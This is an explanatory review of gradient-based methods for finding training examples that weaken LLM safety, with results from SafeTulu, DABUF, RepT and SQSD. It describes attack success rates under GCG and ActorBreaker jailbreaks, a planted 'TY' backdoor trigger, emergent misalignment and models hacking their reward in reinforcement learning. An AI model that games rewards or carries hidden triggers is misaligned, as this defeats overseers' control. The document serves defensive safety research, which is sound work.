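Nautiyal compressed gradients with CountSketch, which randomly assigns each parameter to one of 65,536 buckets, gives each gradient entry a random plus or minus sign, and sums the entries in each bucket. Unrelated entries that share a bucket add noise, but every parameter contributes to the result.

An earlier version of the code kept only the first 65,536 entries of the gradient. These covered about the first 43 rows of the token embedding table, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The tokens of the planted behaviour were elsewhere in the table, so the stored entries did not capture the behaviour at all.

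Leaving out gradient entries is worse than adding noise. For example, the gradients (0, 0, 5) and (0, 0, 4) point in the same direction, but keeping only their first two entries turns both into vectors of zeros. A larger projection reduces random error, but a better reference set or a different threshold can't recover entries that the software never recorded.

SimpleLoRIF also uses only part of the model, the last four blocks. This is a more sensible part, and Reddy and colleagues tested the choice, but on mathematics. The method could miss an example that changes behaviour mainly through earlier blocks. Choe and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that a subset of layers does not capture a training example's full influence. The same concern applies to Wang, Pham and colleagues' reward-hacking detector, which also uses selected layers.

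### One pass or every batch

SimpleLoRIF uses a small model to produce one fixed set of scores in an hour of computing. Developers can reuse the scores for several larger models, and the computing time doesn't grow with the size of those models. An online filter has to score every batch with the model being trained, which is usually larger, but training already includes the backward pass. The extra computation comes from the dot products and the reference examples. For instance, adding 16 reference examples to every batch of 128 would increase the computation by about an eighth if the texts were equally long.

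Stopping after four blocks would save an online filter little time, because the parameter update needs gradients from the other blocks anyway. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, helps more because it freezes the original parameters and trains only small added matrices. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with LoRA on Llama 3.1 8B, each gradient had 21 million entries instead of about 8 billion. The gradients for a step of 128 examples took about 0.7 GB on each of eight GPUs, and LOOM added 5.4 percent to the time per step.

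When a batch doesn't fit in memory, training software processes it in parts and adds up the gradients. Chen and colleagues keep the separate gradients from all parts until the end of the step, because they can't choose the best 64 examples before scoring all 128. A filter with a fixed threshold could select examples from each part immediately if it had already computed the reference direction.

Filters that don't use gradients are faster when scoring is a separate pass. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) reports that scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds by comparing the model's internal activations with a chosen direction, and 1,161 seconds with influence functions, not counting the time to compute the inverse Hessian. The gap would probably be smaller with a method like SimpleLoRIF, which avoids much of the work influence functions require. It would shrink further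 during training, which already runs the model forward and backward on the examples.

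## Building the reference direction

The scores are useful only if the reference direction represents the behaviour the developer cares about. Researchers have built this direction from harmful examples, differences between bad and good examples, and good examples alone. In the formulas below, g(z) is the gradient of the loss on example z and r is the reference direction, so the score of a candidate z is g(z) · r.

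### The mean of harmful examples

The simplest reference is the average gradient of n harmful examples:

r = g_harm = (1/n) Σ_i g(z_i)

*What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) computes the reference direction from only ten harmful answers to requests about illegal activities. It first rescales every gradient to length one, because short texts would otherwise score higher. A candidate's score is the average cosine similarity between its gradient and those of the ten examples.

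This direction contains everything the harmful answers have in common. Besides being harmful, they share a topic and a format and comply with the request, so an ordinary text with any of these other features can score high.

Suppose a toy model has three parameters, which control crime vocabulary, complying with requests, and harmful content. Real parameters don't each control one thing like this. The reference answers explain how to burgle a house, and their mean gradient is (2, 2, 1). The table gives the dot products of three candidates' gradients with this mean and with two corrected directions.

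| Candidate | Gradient | Harmful mean (2, 2, 1) | Harmful minus refusals (0, 4, 1) | Harmful minus harmless answers (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News report on burglaries | (3, 0, 0) | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| List of holiday activities | (0, 2, 0) | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Dangerous medical advice | (0, 1, 2) | 4 | 6 | 2 |

The plain mean ranks the news report above the dangerous advice and doesn't separate the advice from the holiday list. He et al. saw a similar problem in practice. When they used this reference, training on the lowest-ranked examples weakened a model's refusals at least as much as training on the highest-ranked ones.

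### Subtracting safe answers

Their remedy was to collect safe answers to the same harmful prompts, average those gradients too, and subtract:

r = g_harm − g_safe

A candidate's score is now its similarity to the harmful answers minus its similarity to the safe ones. Because both sets of answers respond to the same prompts, the topic contributes about equally to each and largely cancels. In the toy model, if the refusals have a mean gradient of (2, −2, 0), subtracting it from the harmful mean gives (0, 4, 1), and the news report's score drops to zero.

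The holiday list, however, now has the highest score. Refusals share the topic of the harmful answers but not their compliance, so subtracting them makes compliance count for more. The list is a false positive if the developer wants to find harmful content. If the developer wants to stop fine-tuning from weakening refusals, the high score may not be a mistake, because plainly compliant answers could be part of the cause. The top-ranked examples in He et al. included many harmless lists and maths problems, and training on them made models answer harmful requests.

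The weights on the mean gradients also matter. He et al. used two sets of safe answers, one of near-identical refusals and one of more varied ones. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) implements their score with a weight of 1 for the harmful mean and −1 for each safe mean. This adds the shared topic once and subtracts it twice, so text on that topic gets a negative score. A weight of −½ for each safe mean would cancel the topic out.

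Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, apply the same idea to toxic language, with an approximate inverse Hessian:

score = (g_toxic − g_nontoxic) · H⁻¹g(z)

They drew the toxic and non-toxic passages separately, without matching prompts, so the direction can also reflect any difference in subject between the two groups.

### Pairs that differ only in the unwanted part

The difference cancels compliance only if the good examples also comply. If the toy model's reference set included helpful answers about protecting a house from burglars, with a mean gradient of (2, 2, 0), the difference would be (0, 0, 1), and only the dangerous medical advice would score above zero.

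The strictest version uses minimal pairs, which are two answers to the same prompt x_i that differ only in the unwanted part:

r = (1/n) Σ_i [g(x_i, bad answer) − g(x_i, good answer)]

For instance, two programs that save a customer's name to a database might be identical except that one pastes the name straight into the database command, where an attacker could add commands of their own. Tokens before the programs diverge have identical gradients, which cancel exactly in the subtraction. Later shared tokens follow different text, so their gradients cancel only roughly. Rescaling the two programs' gradients separately before subtracting also prevents exact cancellation if their lengths differ.

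Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, get a similar contrast without writing pairs by hand. They sampled ten answers to each of 44 questions from a model with emergent misalignment and had another model rate them. If m_qk is how misaligned answer k to question q is, and m̄_q is the average for that question, the reference is:

r = Σ_q Σ_k (m_qk − m̄_q) g(q, answer k)

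Three answers rated 8, 5 and 2 get weights of 3, 0 and −3. The weights for each question add up to zero, so anything equally present in all its answers, such as writing in English or giving advice, cancels out. Plain cosine similarity to this reference worked almost as well as a method that approximates the inverse Hessian. The reference also didn't depend much on the particular questions used to build it, since half of them gave much the same results as the full set.

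The method needs a model that already misbehaves, and a question whose answers are all equally bad provides no signal. Paired examples isolate one flaw so well that the direction may miss every other kind of harm, and the difference between two nearly equal gradients can be small compared with the noise.

### Several centroids instead of one mean

A single mean also works badly when the reference set covers many kinds of harm. If 25 kinds had orthogonal gradients of equal length, an example that perfectly matched one kind would have a cosine of only 0.2 with the overall mean.

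Reddy and colleagues therefore sort their 43,469 unsafe answers into clusters with similar gradients and compute a mean, or centroid, for each cluster c:

r_c = (1/|c|) Σ_{t in c} g(t)

Each training example is assigned to the centroid it matches best, and its score is the strength of that match. This score equals the example's average similarity to the cluster's members, so it can be computed directly from the compressed gradients.

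Using several centroids can catch a rare kind of harm that a single mean would dilute. But each extra centroid gives a harmless example another chance to score high, and the method doesn't subtract what harmful and harmless answers share. Reddy and colleagues' filter removed a plain refusal of an illegal request. It also removed 39 and 41 percent of two subsets built for safety training, compared with 20 percent of the data overall. A likely reason is that these examples share topics with harmful ones, and removing refusals works against the filter's purpose.

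### A trusted direction

A developer who can't describe the bad behaviour can start from good behaviour and look for examples that conflict with it. Shu and colleagues, whose filter cuts at zero, use the gradient of the average loss on n trusted answers:

r_good = (1/n) Σ_i ∇ loss(answer_i given prompt_i)

*Two to Tango* (2026) uses safe answers to safety prompts, selecting those that the model is preserving poorly and that conflict with the new task. It then keeps the training examples compatible with the selected answers.

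*GradAlign* (2026) does without written answers. The model tries each of m validation problems k times, and the reference is the average reinforcement learning gradient:

r_good = (1/m) Σ_i (1/k) Σ_j A_ij ∇ log π(rollout_ij given problem_i)

Here π is the probability the model assigns to the rollout, and A_ij is the rollout's advantage. Moving along this direction increases reward, so the method compares it with the same kind of gradient for each candidate training problem. The reference is built from text the model itself produces, but the reward on the validation problems has to be sound, because if the model can hack it, the reference direction will reinforce hacking.

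A trusted direction can catch kinds of harm nobody has thought of if they damage the good behaviour, but it misses harm that leaves that behaviour intact. For example, if the trusted direction is (1, 0), a rollout with gradient (1, 3) passes even though most of its gradient is orthogonal to that direction. The filter can also discard useful data about unrelated skills. Such examples have dot products near zero, so the sign depends largely on noise, and a threshold at zero could remove close to half of them.

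### Which tokens should count?

The gradient of an answer is the sum of its tokens' gradients, so a developer can leave some tokens out. He and colleagues count only the first ten tokens of the response:

g(z) = ∇ Σ_{t=1..10} −log p(token_t given the preceding text)

Their reason is that the opening usually shows whether the model is refusing or helping. In one comparison, ten tokens worked better than five.

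Building the direction from openings suits a filter meant to protect refusals, but the result is largely a direction for complying, so it can't detect a security hole in the thirtieth line of a program. Reddy and colleagues use whole documents. They found that truncating texts worked in their maths test but thought it unlikely to work on longer documents.

Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, point out that most of the words in long harmful answers are harmless. They measured how well single tokens worked as references using the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is roughly the filter's average precision as the threshold loosens. Random ranking would score about 0.002 here. Words such as "and", "the" and "on" scored between 0.04 and 0.07, while "poison", "commit" and "weapon" scored between 0.13 and 0.27.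 Adding more of the best tokens to the reference improved filtering at first, then made it worse.

Pan and colleagues had to know which training examples were unsafe to identify the best tokens, so a developer can't just keep those tokens. Their method, DABUF, changes the reference text instead. A safety classifier screens the training data, people check the examples it flags (fewer than 200), and the confirmed unsafe ones become the reference set. DABUF then ranks all the training data by cosine similarity to that set's gradient.

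To test it, Pan and colleagues took 97 unsafe conversations and 127 with safe responses from the ToxicChat dataset and mixed them into about 41,600 ordinary ones. A separate test used 65 unsafe and 121 safe examples from another dataset, XSTest-Response. With Llama 3 8B, replacing the model's own harmful outputs with confirmed training examples raised the AUPRC from 0.047 to 0.52 on ToxicChat and from 0.354 to 0.741 on XSTest-Response. WildGuard, a classifier trained to detect harmful text, scored 0.445 and 0.859 respectively.

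They also removed the 100 top-ranked examples and retrained. The table gives the attack success rate, in percent.

| Model and test | No filter | WildGuard | DABUF | Ordinary data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, ToxicChat | 93.3 | 90.0 | 86.7 | 66.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, XSTest-Response | 50 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ToxicChat | 90.0 | 80.0 | 66.7 | 83.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, XSTest-Response | 100 | 20 | 15 | 70 |

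DABUF was the best filter in every row, but the tests had only 30 and 20 prompts, so some of its leads over WildGuard are a single answer. Filtered data could beat ordinary data alone because it still included safe responses to harmful prompts.

Removing noisy tokens is a less certain explanation for why DABUF works, since the confirmed examples are full of common words too. The confirmed examples also come from the same source as the unsafe examples DABUF has to find, which could help explain its results. On ToxicChat, 51 of Llama's 100 top-ranked examples were unsafe. A filter that only recognised ToxicChat conversations, safe or unsafe, would have found about 43, and some of the 51 may have been the reference examples. The XSTest-Response result is stronger, with 57 unsafe examples compared with about 35 expected from recognising the source alone.

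The diluted-signal explanation fits better with a test on short answers. In a set of 10,000 biographies, Pan and colleagues relabelled 150 female physicians as nurses, then trained models to name each person's occupation. The model's own biased answers worked as the reference, without any confirmed training examples, and 61 to 67 of the 100 top-ranked biographies had been relabelled.

Coalson and colleagues select tokens in the training data instead. To find the clusters they penalise, they score every token separately, favour documents with many high-scoring tokens, and include the neighbouring words.

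### Where the reference text comes from

The same words can have different gradients in different contexts, because each layer's inputs and error vectors depend on the preceding text.

If a developer tells a model to play a villain and uses the resulting conversation as a harmful reference, the instruction already makes a harmful answer likely, so the model's prediction errors on that answer are small. Training on the conversation would mostly strengthen the link between the instruction and the answer. In real training data, the harmful answer follows an ordinary question, and its gradient could have little in common with the reference gradient even if the answers were worded identically. Deleting the instruction before computing the gradient would help, although the answer might still read like a villain's lines.

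Answers from a different model can cause a similar mismatch. Reddy and colleagues tested whether insecure code scored higher than secure code in models with emergent misalignment, using the models' harmful answers as references. When they used a Mistral model's answers as references for a Qwen model, the AUC fell from 0.604 to 0.247, so secure code usually scored higher. The reverse swap lowered the AUC only from 0.865 to 0.832.

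The model's own answers aren't always a good reference. Coalson and colleagues found that their model's answers were too rarely toxic and too similar to each other, so they used a curated collection instead. Pan and colleagues' long outputs were too noisy. Paulo and colleagues did well with sampled answers, probably in part because their weights cancel the ordinary content the answers share.

### Directions in activation space

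A model's activations are the numbers it computes inside its layers as it processes text. Researchers can find a direction in these numbers that corresponds to a concept. A linear probe is a simple classifier that finds such a direction from labelled examples. A persona vector is a direction for a character trait such as "evil" or sycophancy.

Kowal and colleagues combine these directions with gradients. Their score, Concept Influence, replaces the gradient of a reference answer's loss with the gradient of the activation along a concept direction v:

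score = ∇(v · a(q)) · H⁻¹∇loss(z)

Here a(q) is the activation on a test text q. Apart from its sign, the score estimates how much training on z would strengthen the concept when the model processes q.

They derive two cheaper scores from it, which they describe as first-order approximations. Let J_q and J_z describe how the parameters affect the activations on q and z, and let e be the gradient of z's loss with respect to its activations. Dropping the Hessian gives v · (J_q J_zᵀ)e. Replacing the matrix J_q J_zᵀ with the identity leaves v · e, which needs no gradients of the parameters. For a training example with prompt x and answer y, they then replace e with the difference between the activations on y and on the model's own answer y′:

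projection difference = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Leaving out the model's own answer gives the cheapest score:

vector filter = v · a(x, y)

The derivation shows how the methods are related but doesn't guarantee that they agree. The matrix J_q J_zᵀ describes how learning from one text carries over to another, which is what a gradient filter is supposed to measure. The evidence for the shortcuts therefore has to come from experiments.

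The vector filter was over 20 times as fast as Concept Influence. Projection difference was only 8.2 times as fast, because it requires the model to generate its own answer to every prompt.

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on four datasets. Half of each dataset was good, and the other half contained biased opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code, or mistaken solutions to maths problems. They removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained, and had another model rate how "evil" the answers were. Concept Influence reduced the trait most reliably. The scores that take little compute beat ordinary influence functions on the opinions and medical advice, but the vector filter sometimes failed completely on the maths mistakes.

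That failure makes sense because bad medical advice can activate an "evil" direction when the model merely reads it. A wrong sum probably doesn't, even if training on many wrong sums makes the model behave badly. The vector filter is therefore closer to a content classifier than to a gradient filter. He et al. found a related problem when they compared texts by their activations. Activations ranked maths problems in the wrong order of harmfulness, while gradients ranked them correctly.

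Kowal and colleagues think the scores that take little compute are good enough when the training data and the behaviour of concern come from similar domains. A test on OpenAssistant, a collection of real conversations, supports this. Training on the full dataset raised a model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5 percent that the vector filter rated safest produced the same instruction-following score and an "evil" score of 0.8.

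Activation directions may also need to be recomputed less often. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) extracted three concept directions before and after reinforcement learning, and the two versions of each direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, even when the model had learned to hack its reward.

In reinforcement learning, though, a gradient depends on the sign of the advantage, which activations leave out. A hack with a negative advantage has a gradient opposite in sign to a rewarded hack's, so a gradient filter can keep the penalized hack, while an activation score would flag both.

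## Finding harmful examples in fine-tuning data

The filter's second assumption is that undesirable examples share a gradient direction and that a small reference set captures it. This is easiest to test in supervised fine-tuning, where the examples are fixed before training. Researchers can rank the examples by their gradient similarity to the reference set, train separate models on the top and bottom of the ranking, and compare how often each model answers harmful requests.

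### Harmless examples that weaken refusals

He and colleagues ran this kind of test on Llama 2 7B Chat. They took Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of instructions with answers, and used keywords to remove harmful requests and refusals. They scored each remaining example by its gradient's similarity to the gradients of ten harmful answers, minus its similarity to the gradients of safe answers to the same requests. Then they fine-tuned the model on the 100 highest-scoring examples and gave it 520 harmful requests. The original model had not given a fully harmful answer to any of them. The table gives the attack success rate in percent, averaged over five runs.

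| Fine-tuning data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0 | 8.2 |
| 100 examples chosen by gradient | 66.5 | 53.3 |
| 100 examples chosen by activations | 71.0 | 31.8 |
| The whole dataset | 34.6 | 44.8 |

The harmless examples selected from Alpaca using gradients did as much damage as a hundred openly harmful examples, which gave a rate of 65.8 percent. Reddy and colleagues attribute a rate of over 70 percent to gradients, but that figure came from the activation method, which did much worse on Dolly.

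The results depended heavily on the choice of reference. When the researchers used the harmful answers alone, the top 100 examples from Dolly gave a rate of 4.9 percent and the bottom 100 gave 47.9 percent, the opposite of the expected order. Subtracting the safe answers changed the rates to 53.3 percent for the top 100 and 17.5 percent for the bottom 100.

Of the 100 examples at the top of the Alpaca ranking, 45 asked for a list. With hate speech as the reference, 32 were maths or unit-conversion questions. He et al. then tested whether these formats were a cause. Training on 100 random maths examples gave a rate of 56.3 percent, and training on 100 random lists gave 39.4 percent. They also rewrote the answers in 100 random examples as lists, for instance by putting "1." at the start. This raised the rate from 13.0 to 55.5 percent, although the answers still contained much the same information.

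One possible explanation is that refusals usually begin with words such as "I'm sorry", and training on lists makes the model more likely to open with "1." instead. If so, the shared direction leads away from refusing, which is weaker evidence that all kinds of bad data share a direction.

The similarities were also small. Lists had an average cosine of 0.05 with the harmful answers, compared with about −0.04 for random examples. If a filter compressed gradients to 128 numbers, the compression noise in each score would be about as large as this difference.

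Most of these tests trained a model on the worst examples alone. Filtering instead removes those examples and trains on the rest, which helps only if the removed examples cause much of the damage. He et al. came closest to testing this with GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. A model trained on the 100 problems least similar to the harmful reference had an attack success rate of 19.4 percent, compared with 41.0 percent for one trained on 100 random problems. Its maths accuracy was slightly lower, at 19.2 percent against 21.0 percent.

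### Removing a fifth of Tulu 3

Reddy and colleagues tested removal on a much larger scale, using Tulu 3, an open fine-tuning dataset with 939,343 examples. They removed the 20 percent most similar to their 43,469 unsafe answers and named the remainder SafeTulu.

For comparison, they also removed 20 percent of the data in three other ways: at random, by the method of He and colleagues, and by the ratings of an 8-billion-parameter judge model that rated how unsafe each example was. They trained four models on each version of the data, three times each with different random seeds.

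The main test was GCG, an automated attack that uses the model's gradients to find a string of tokens that, when added to a harmful request, makes the model more likely to comply. The table gives the attack's success rate in percent.

| Model | All data | Random removal | Judge | He and colleagues' method | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 46.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 35.3 | 30.3 |
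| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 49.0 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 9.3 | 7.0 |

SafeTulu had the lowest rate for every model. The paper's headline reduction of up to 22 percent is the relative fall for Qwen, or 10.7 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B had a larger relative fall, 40 percent, but this was only 4.7 points, and removing examples at random lowered the rate by 2 points.

The gains were smaller on ActorBreaker, an attack that spreads a harmful request over several turns and starts with innocent questions about related people or objects. SafeTulu lowered the attack's success rate from 43.0 to 36.3 percent on Qwen, from 42.7 to 39.7 on the small Llama, from 47.0 to 43.3 on Olmo and from 41.7 to 37.7 on the large Llama. For Qwen and the large Llama, the difference is about one and a half times its standard error, so chance could explain it.

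The models kept most of their abilities in maths, programming, medicine and following instructions. They also refused harmless requests about as often as before, so the lower attack rates don't simply come from models that refuse more.

All six authors list DatologyAI, a data-curation company, as an affiliation, so they have a commercial interest in showing that filtering data works. They released SafeTulu, so others can repeat the training.

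### How strong were the competing filters?

The judge rated examples in whole numbers from 0 to 5. Few Tulu 3 examples look harmful, so a quota of 20 percent probably included every example rated above 0 and some rated 0. Reddy and colleagues broke ties at random.

The removal rates fit this explanation. The judge's filter removed between 15.4 and 15.7 percent of seven very different subsets, including maths, code, tables and scientific texts. If nearly every example in those subsets had a rating of 0, about three quarters of all the examples this filter removed were chosen at random. Reddy and colleagues instead interpret the similar rates as a sign that the judge responds only to surface content. When they lowered the quota to 10 percent, the judge's filter came within 1.3 points of the gradient filter on Llama 3.2 1B.

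The comparison with He and colleagues' method has a similar problem. He and colleagues built their average from ten harmful answers about illegal activities, and suspected that a wider mix would make it noisier. Reddy and colleagues built theirs from a collection covering many kinds of harm. Their own filter avoids this weakness by using several centroids. It worked better even though it doesn't subtract safe answers, so subtraction may matter less when each centroid represents a narrower kind of harm.

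The removed examples hint at what the filter detects. In one maths subset, Python error messages were 1.7 times as common among the removed examples as among the kept ones. In another subset, the filter tended to remove simple requests to write a Python function and keep calculus problems. Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct answers teach a model to comply at once, which would match the earlier findings about lists. Length alone doesn't explain the pattern, since the removed examples were clearly shorter in only 6 of the 11 major subsets. Reddy and colleagues stress that these are only correlations, and they did not retrain without each type of example. Maths as a whole did not stand out, as the filter removed 19.4 percent of a set of grade-school problems, about the average for the dataset, and only 7.9 percent of a harder set.

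### Searching for planted examples

Gradient methods have done much worse on a different kind of test, which mixes known harmful examples into ordinary data and checks whether a method can find them. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, a follow-up to their earlier negative result on influence functions. They mixed 250 harmful examples with 4,750 ordinary Alpaca examples. After fine-tuning on the mixture, three models gave harmful answers to at least 99 percent of harmful test requests. For each request, the researchers ranked the training examples by estimated influence on the answer. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, where random ranking would score about 0.05.

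| Method | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.086 | 0.116 | 0.222 |
| TracIn | 0.117 | 0.261 | 0.172 |
| TracIn with rescaled layers | 0.332 | 0.561 | 0.592 |
| LESS | 0.591 | 0.728 | 0.642 |
| RepT | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 |

LESS was the best method that used parameter gradients, but it would still make a poor filter for this dataset. On Llama 2, an average of 60 of its 250 top-ranked examples were harmful, so removing all 250 would leave 190 harmful ones in the data. Its precision also fell as model size increased. In a separate comparison, 85 percent of its top 100 examples were harmful for Llama 2 7B and 38 percent for Llama 2 70B.

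Li and colleagues' method, RepT, uses gradients with respect to internal representations instead of parameters. For each example, it takes the model's activations at the last token of the prompt and the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at the first token of the answer, both from the same layer. The gradient describes how the activations would have to change to make the answer more likely. RepT concatenates the two vectors and compares examples by cosine similarity.

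For a single layer, the dot product of two examples' parameter gradients multiplies the similarity of their inputs by the similarity of their error vectors. RepT adds the two similarities instead, so two examples with the same kind of prompt can score high together even if their answers would change the model in different ways.

This probably helped RepT in the test. The harmful training examples and the test requests came from one collection and the ordinary examples from another, so a method that only recognised harmful requests would have scored almost perfectly. Li and colleagues also planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, by starting some prompts with the token "TY" and altering the sentiment of the answers. RepT scored 1.000 again, while the gradient methods scored close to chance. But every planted prompt contained the same trigger as the test prompts,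 so recognising the trigger was again enough.

Coalson and colleagues also found that standard influence functions were ineffective at identifying toxic training records, but their token-level version worked well. It reduced toxicity by up to 3 times compared with other approaches such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The gradients evidently contained useful information that whole-document scores obscured.

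### Why the results conflict

The two groups of experiments differ in how much they penalize flagging harmless examples. Li and colleagues counted every ordinary example near the top of a ranking as an error. SafeTulu leaves out about 188,000 examples, and the attack success rate can fall even if most of them were harmless, as long as the filter also caught enough of the damaging ones. Tolerating these false positives is useful when harmful influence is spread thinly over a large dataset. It is much less useful against a few hundred planted examples, because the ones the filter misses may be enough to change the model.

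The data also differs in whether harmful examples resemble the behaviour they cause. Planted harmful answers do, which makes them easy to find from activations. A shopping list doesn't look like instructions for a crime, so detecting it requires estimating what training on it would do. Experiments on Dolly by He and colleagues suggest that gradients have an advantage in such cases.

Li and colleagues also compared each training example with one harmful answer at a time, while the successful filters average the gradients of many reference examples. Averaging keeps what the gradients have in common and reduces what is peculiar to each. If the peculiar parts are independent, averaging ten gradients reduces them to about a third of their original size.

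Normalisation explains another part of the gap. Li and colleagues found that short answers have longer gradients, which distorts dot products. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* traces the effect to two tokens. The first token of an answer is hard to predict because the answer could begin in many ways. The end-of-text token is also hard to predict when it comes early, because most answers in the data are longer.

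Fine-tuning software often averages the loss over an answer's tokens, so these two errors raise the average less in a long answer than in a short one. Suppose each of the two tokens has a loss of 6 and every other token has a loss of 1. The average loss is then 3.5 for a 4-token answer and 1.25 for a 40-token answer. The higher loss usually produces a larger gradient, so the short answer ranks higher for reasons unrelated to safety.

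Rescaling corrects for this and improved TracIn on all three models in the table, but it does not always help. When Li and colleagues planted factual errors, such as giving the chemical symbol of silver as Na, plain TracIn scored between 0.55 and 0.70 and LESS only between 0.25 and 0.33. The planted answers they show are single sentences, so a bias towards short answers may have helped TracIn find them.

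### Measuring drift towards danger

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* builds its reference directions from complete training runs. To get a danger direction, the researchers fine-tuned a model on 3,000 unsafe answers and subtracted its original parameters from the new ones. They computed a safety direction the same way after training the model with DPO to prefer safe answers.

They then fine-tuned three models on ordinary data from Alpaca and Dolly and tracked how far the parameters drifted in each direction. Drift in the danger direction grew steadily, while drift in the safety direction stayed near zero. On Qwen3 8B, the model's safety score fell slowly at first, from about 5 to 4, and then dropped below 1 even though the drift had slowed. So a small update may do little harm early in training but much more later. However, fine-tuning on unsafe answers also teaches a new style and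 format, so some of the drift might have nothing to do with safety.

The paper's scoring method, sample-level quantification of safety degradation (SQSD), measures how much each example contributes to this drift. Let u_m be the change that one training step on example z would make to weight matrix m, rescaled to length one. Let d_m and s_m be the danger and safety directions for that matrix, also of length one. The score adds up the differences over all the matrices:

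SQSD(z) = Σ_m (u_m · d_m − u_m · s_m)

To test it, the researchers ranked the examples in each dataset, divided them into five groups of 1,000 and fine-tuned a separate model on each group. If the scores are right, the attack success rate should fall from one group to the next. The table shows the rates in percent for Dolly, with the highest-risk group first. The reward model is an existing model that reads each example and rates its safety.

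| Model and scoring method | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, SQSD | 71.3 | 29.5 | 10.2 | 7.3 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, He and colleagues' method | 3.5 | 28.9 | 38.7 | 22.4 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, reward model | 59.8 | 14.9 | 4.6 | 13.8 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SQSD | 79.8 | 57.3 | 37.5 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, He and colleagues' method | 56.6 | 50.4 | 35.6 | 22.2 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reward model | 67.6 | 43.3 | 18.6 | 37.8 | 20.2 |

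SQSD ranked the groups correctly in 10 of 12 settings, which covered three models, two datasets and two danger directions. The gradient method of He and colleagues did so in one of six. That version of the method weights the safe answers twice as heavily as the harmful ones, which may explain some of its failures.

The reward model came closer to SQSD, with an average difference of 43.8 points between its first and last groups, compared with 49.9 for SQSD. Scoring the text alone therefore identified the extremes nearly as well, but it was worse at ordering the groups in between.

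The result for SQSD is also somewhat optimistic. The scores depend on which saved copy of the model supplies the gradients, and the researchers preferred copies whose safety was most sensitive to further drift. But in three of the 12 settings they used a lower-ranked copy, following their policy of doing so when the first choice's scores did not predict the damage consistently. A developer who hasn't yet trained on the data couldn't make that choice.

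Without rescaling, the difference between the first and last groups for Qwen3 8B on Dolly fell from 68.7 points to 12.5, and the groups were no longer in the correct order. The top group consisted of very short answers, averaging 12 tokens. Using only the danger direction preserved most of the difference, at 64.5 points, but the groups were again out of order.

Reddy and colleagues describe two further approaches. SEAL (Shen et al., 2025) learns which examples to keep by minimising the loss on a safe dataset, and ranks each text by comparing one model's loss on it with that of a second model trained only on the fine-tuning data. DataShield (Zhang et al., 2026) ranks texts by how far they shift a model's activations along a direction that separates compliance from refusal.

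### Filtering by gradient size alone

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) filters each batch online, using the current model and no reference direction. It first drops examples whose loss is more than one standard deviation from the batch average. It then keeps the remaining examples whose gradient lengths are closest to the median, up to 20 percent of the batch. The filter increases training time by about half.

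They fine-tuned three models on four datasets in turn, covering general instructions, maths, medicine and reading comprehension. The table gives the attack success rate in percent, averaged over training stages and three seeds.

| Model | All data | Random sampling | Filter by gradient size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.7 | 31.1 | 10.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.2 | 31.9 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.6 | 11.8 | 6.0 |

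Random sampling accounted for between a fifth and almost half of the improvement, but the filter clearly added to it. Average task performance rose for both Qwen models and stayed about the same for Llama. Keeping the examples with the shortest gradients made the models even safer but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

Most of the examples with long gradients were not harmful. In a sample from Dolly, their answers averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for the middle group, and many of the examples were classification tasks or questions with brief factual answers. Bach and colleagues attribute the long gradients to a mismatch in format, since the models normally give long answers. They suggest that training on such examples makes a model behave more as it did before safety training.

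This creates a problem for claims about direction, because a dot product also depends on the gradient's length. If every training example had the same positive cosine with the reference, ranking by dot product would give the same order as ranking by gradient length. A filter could then reduce attack success without any contribution from the reference direction. A safety improvement alone therefore doesn't show that a filter has found a harmful direction. The filter must also outperform one that uses only gradient length, which Reddy and colleagues did not include in their comparisons.

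Bach and colleagues compared gradients with the direction from the safety-trained model back to its pretrained version to see whether they aligned. They used only the 1,000 parameters that safety training had changed most in a given part of the model. In one part of Qwen's last layer, the average cosine was 0.119 for examples with long gradients and 0.104 for the middle group. The difference is small, and they found none in the middle layers. They say their method doesn't depend on this effect.

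They also argue that gradient size is not the whole explanation, because gradient clipping lowered Qwen2.5's attack success rate only from 36.7 to 31.2 percent. But ordinary clipping shrinks the combined gradient of a batch, after the largest gradients have had the most effect on its direction. The AdamW optimiser also rescales its updates, which can undo much of the shrinking. Clipping each example's gradient separately would be a better test of whether size causes the harm.

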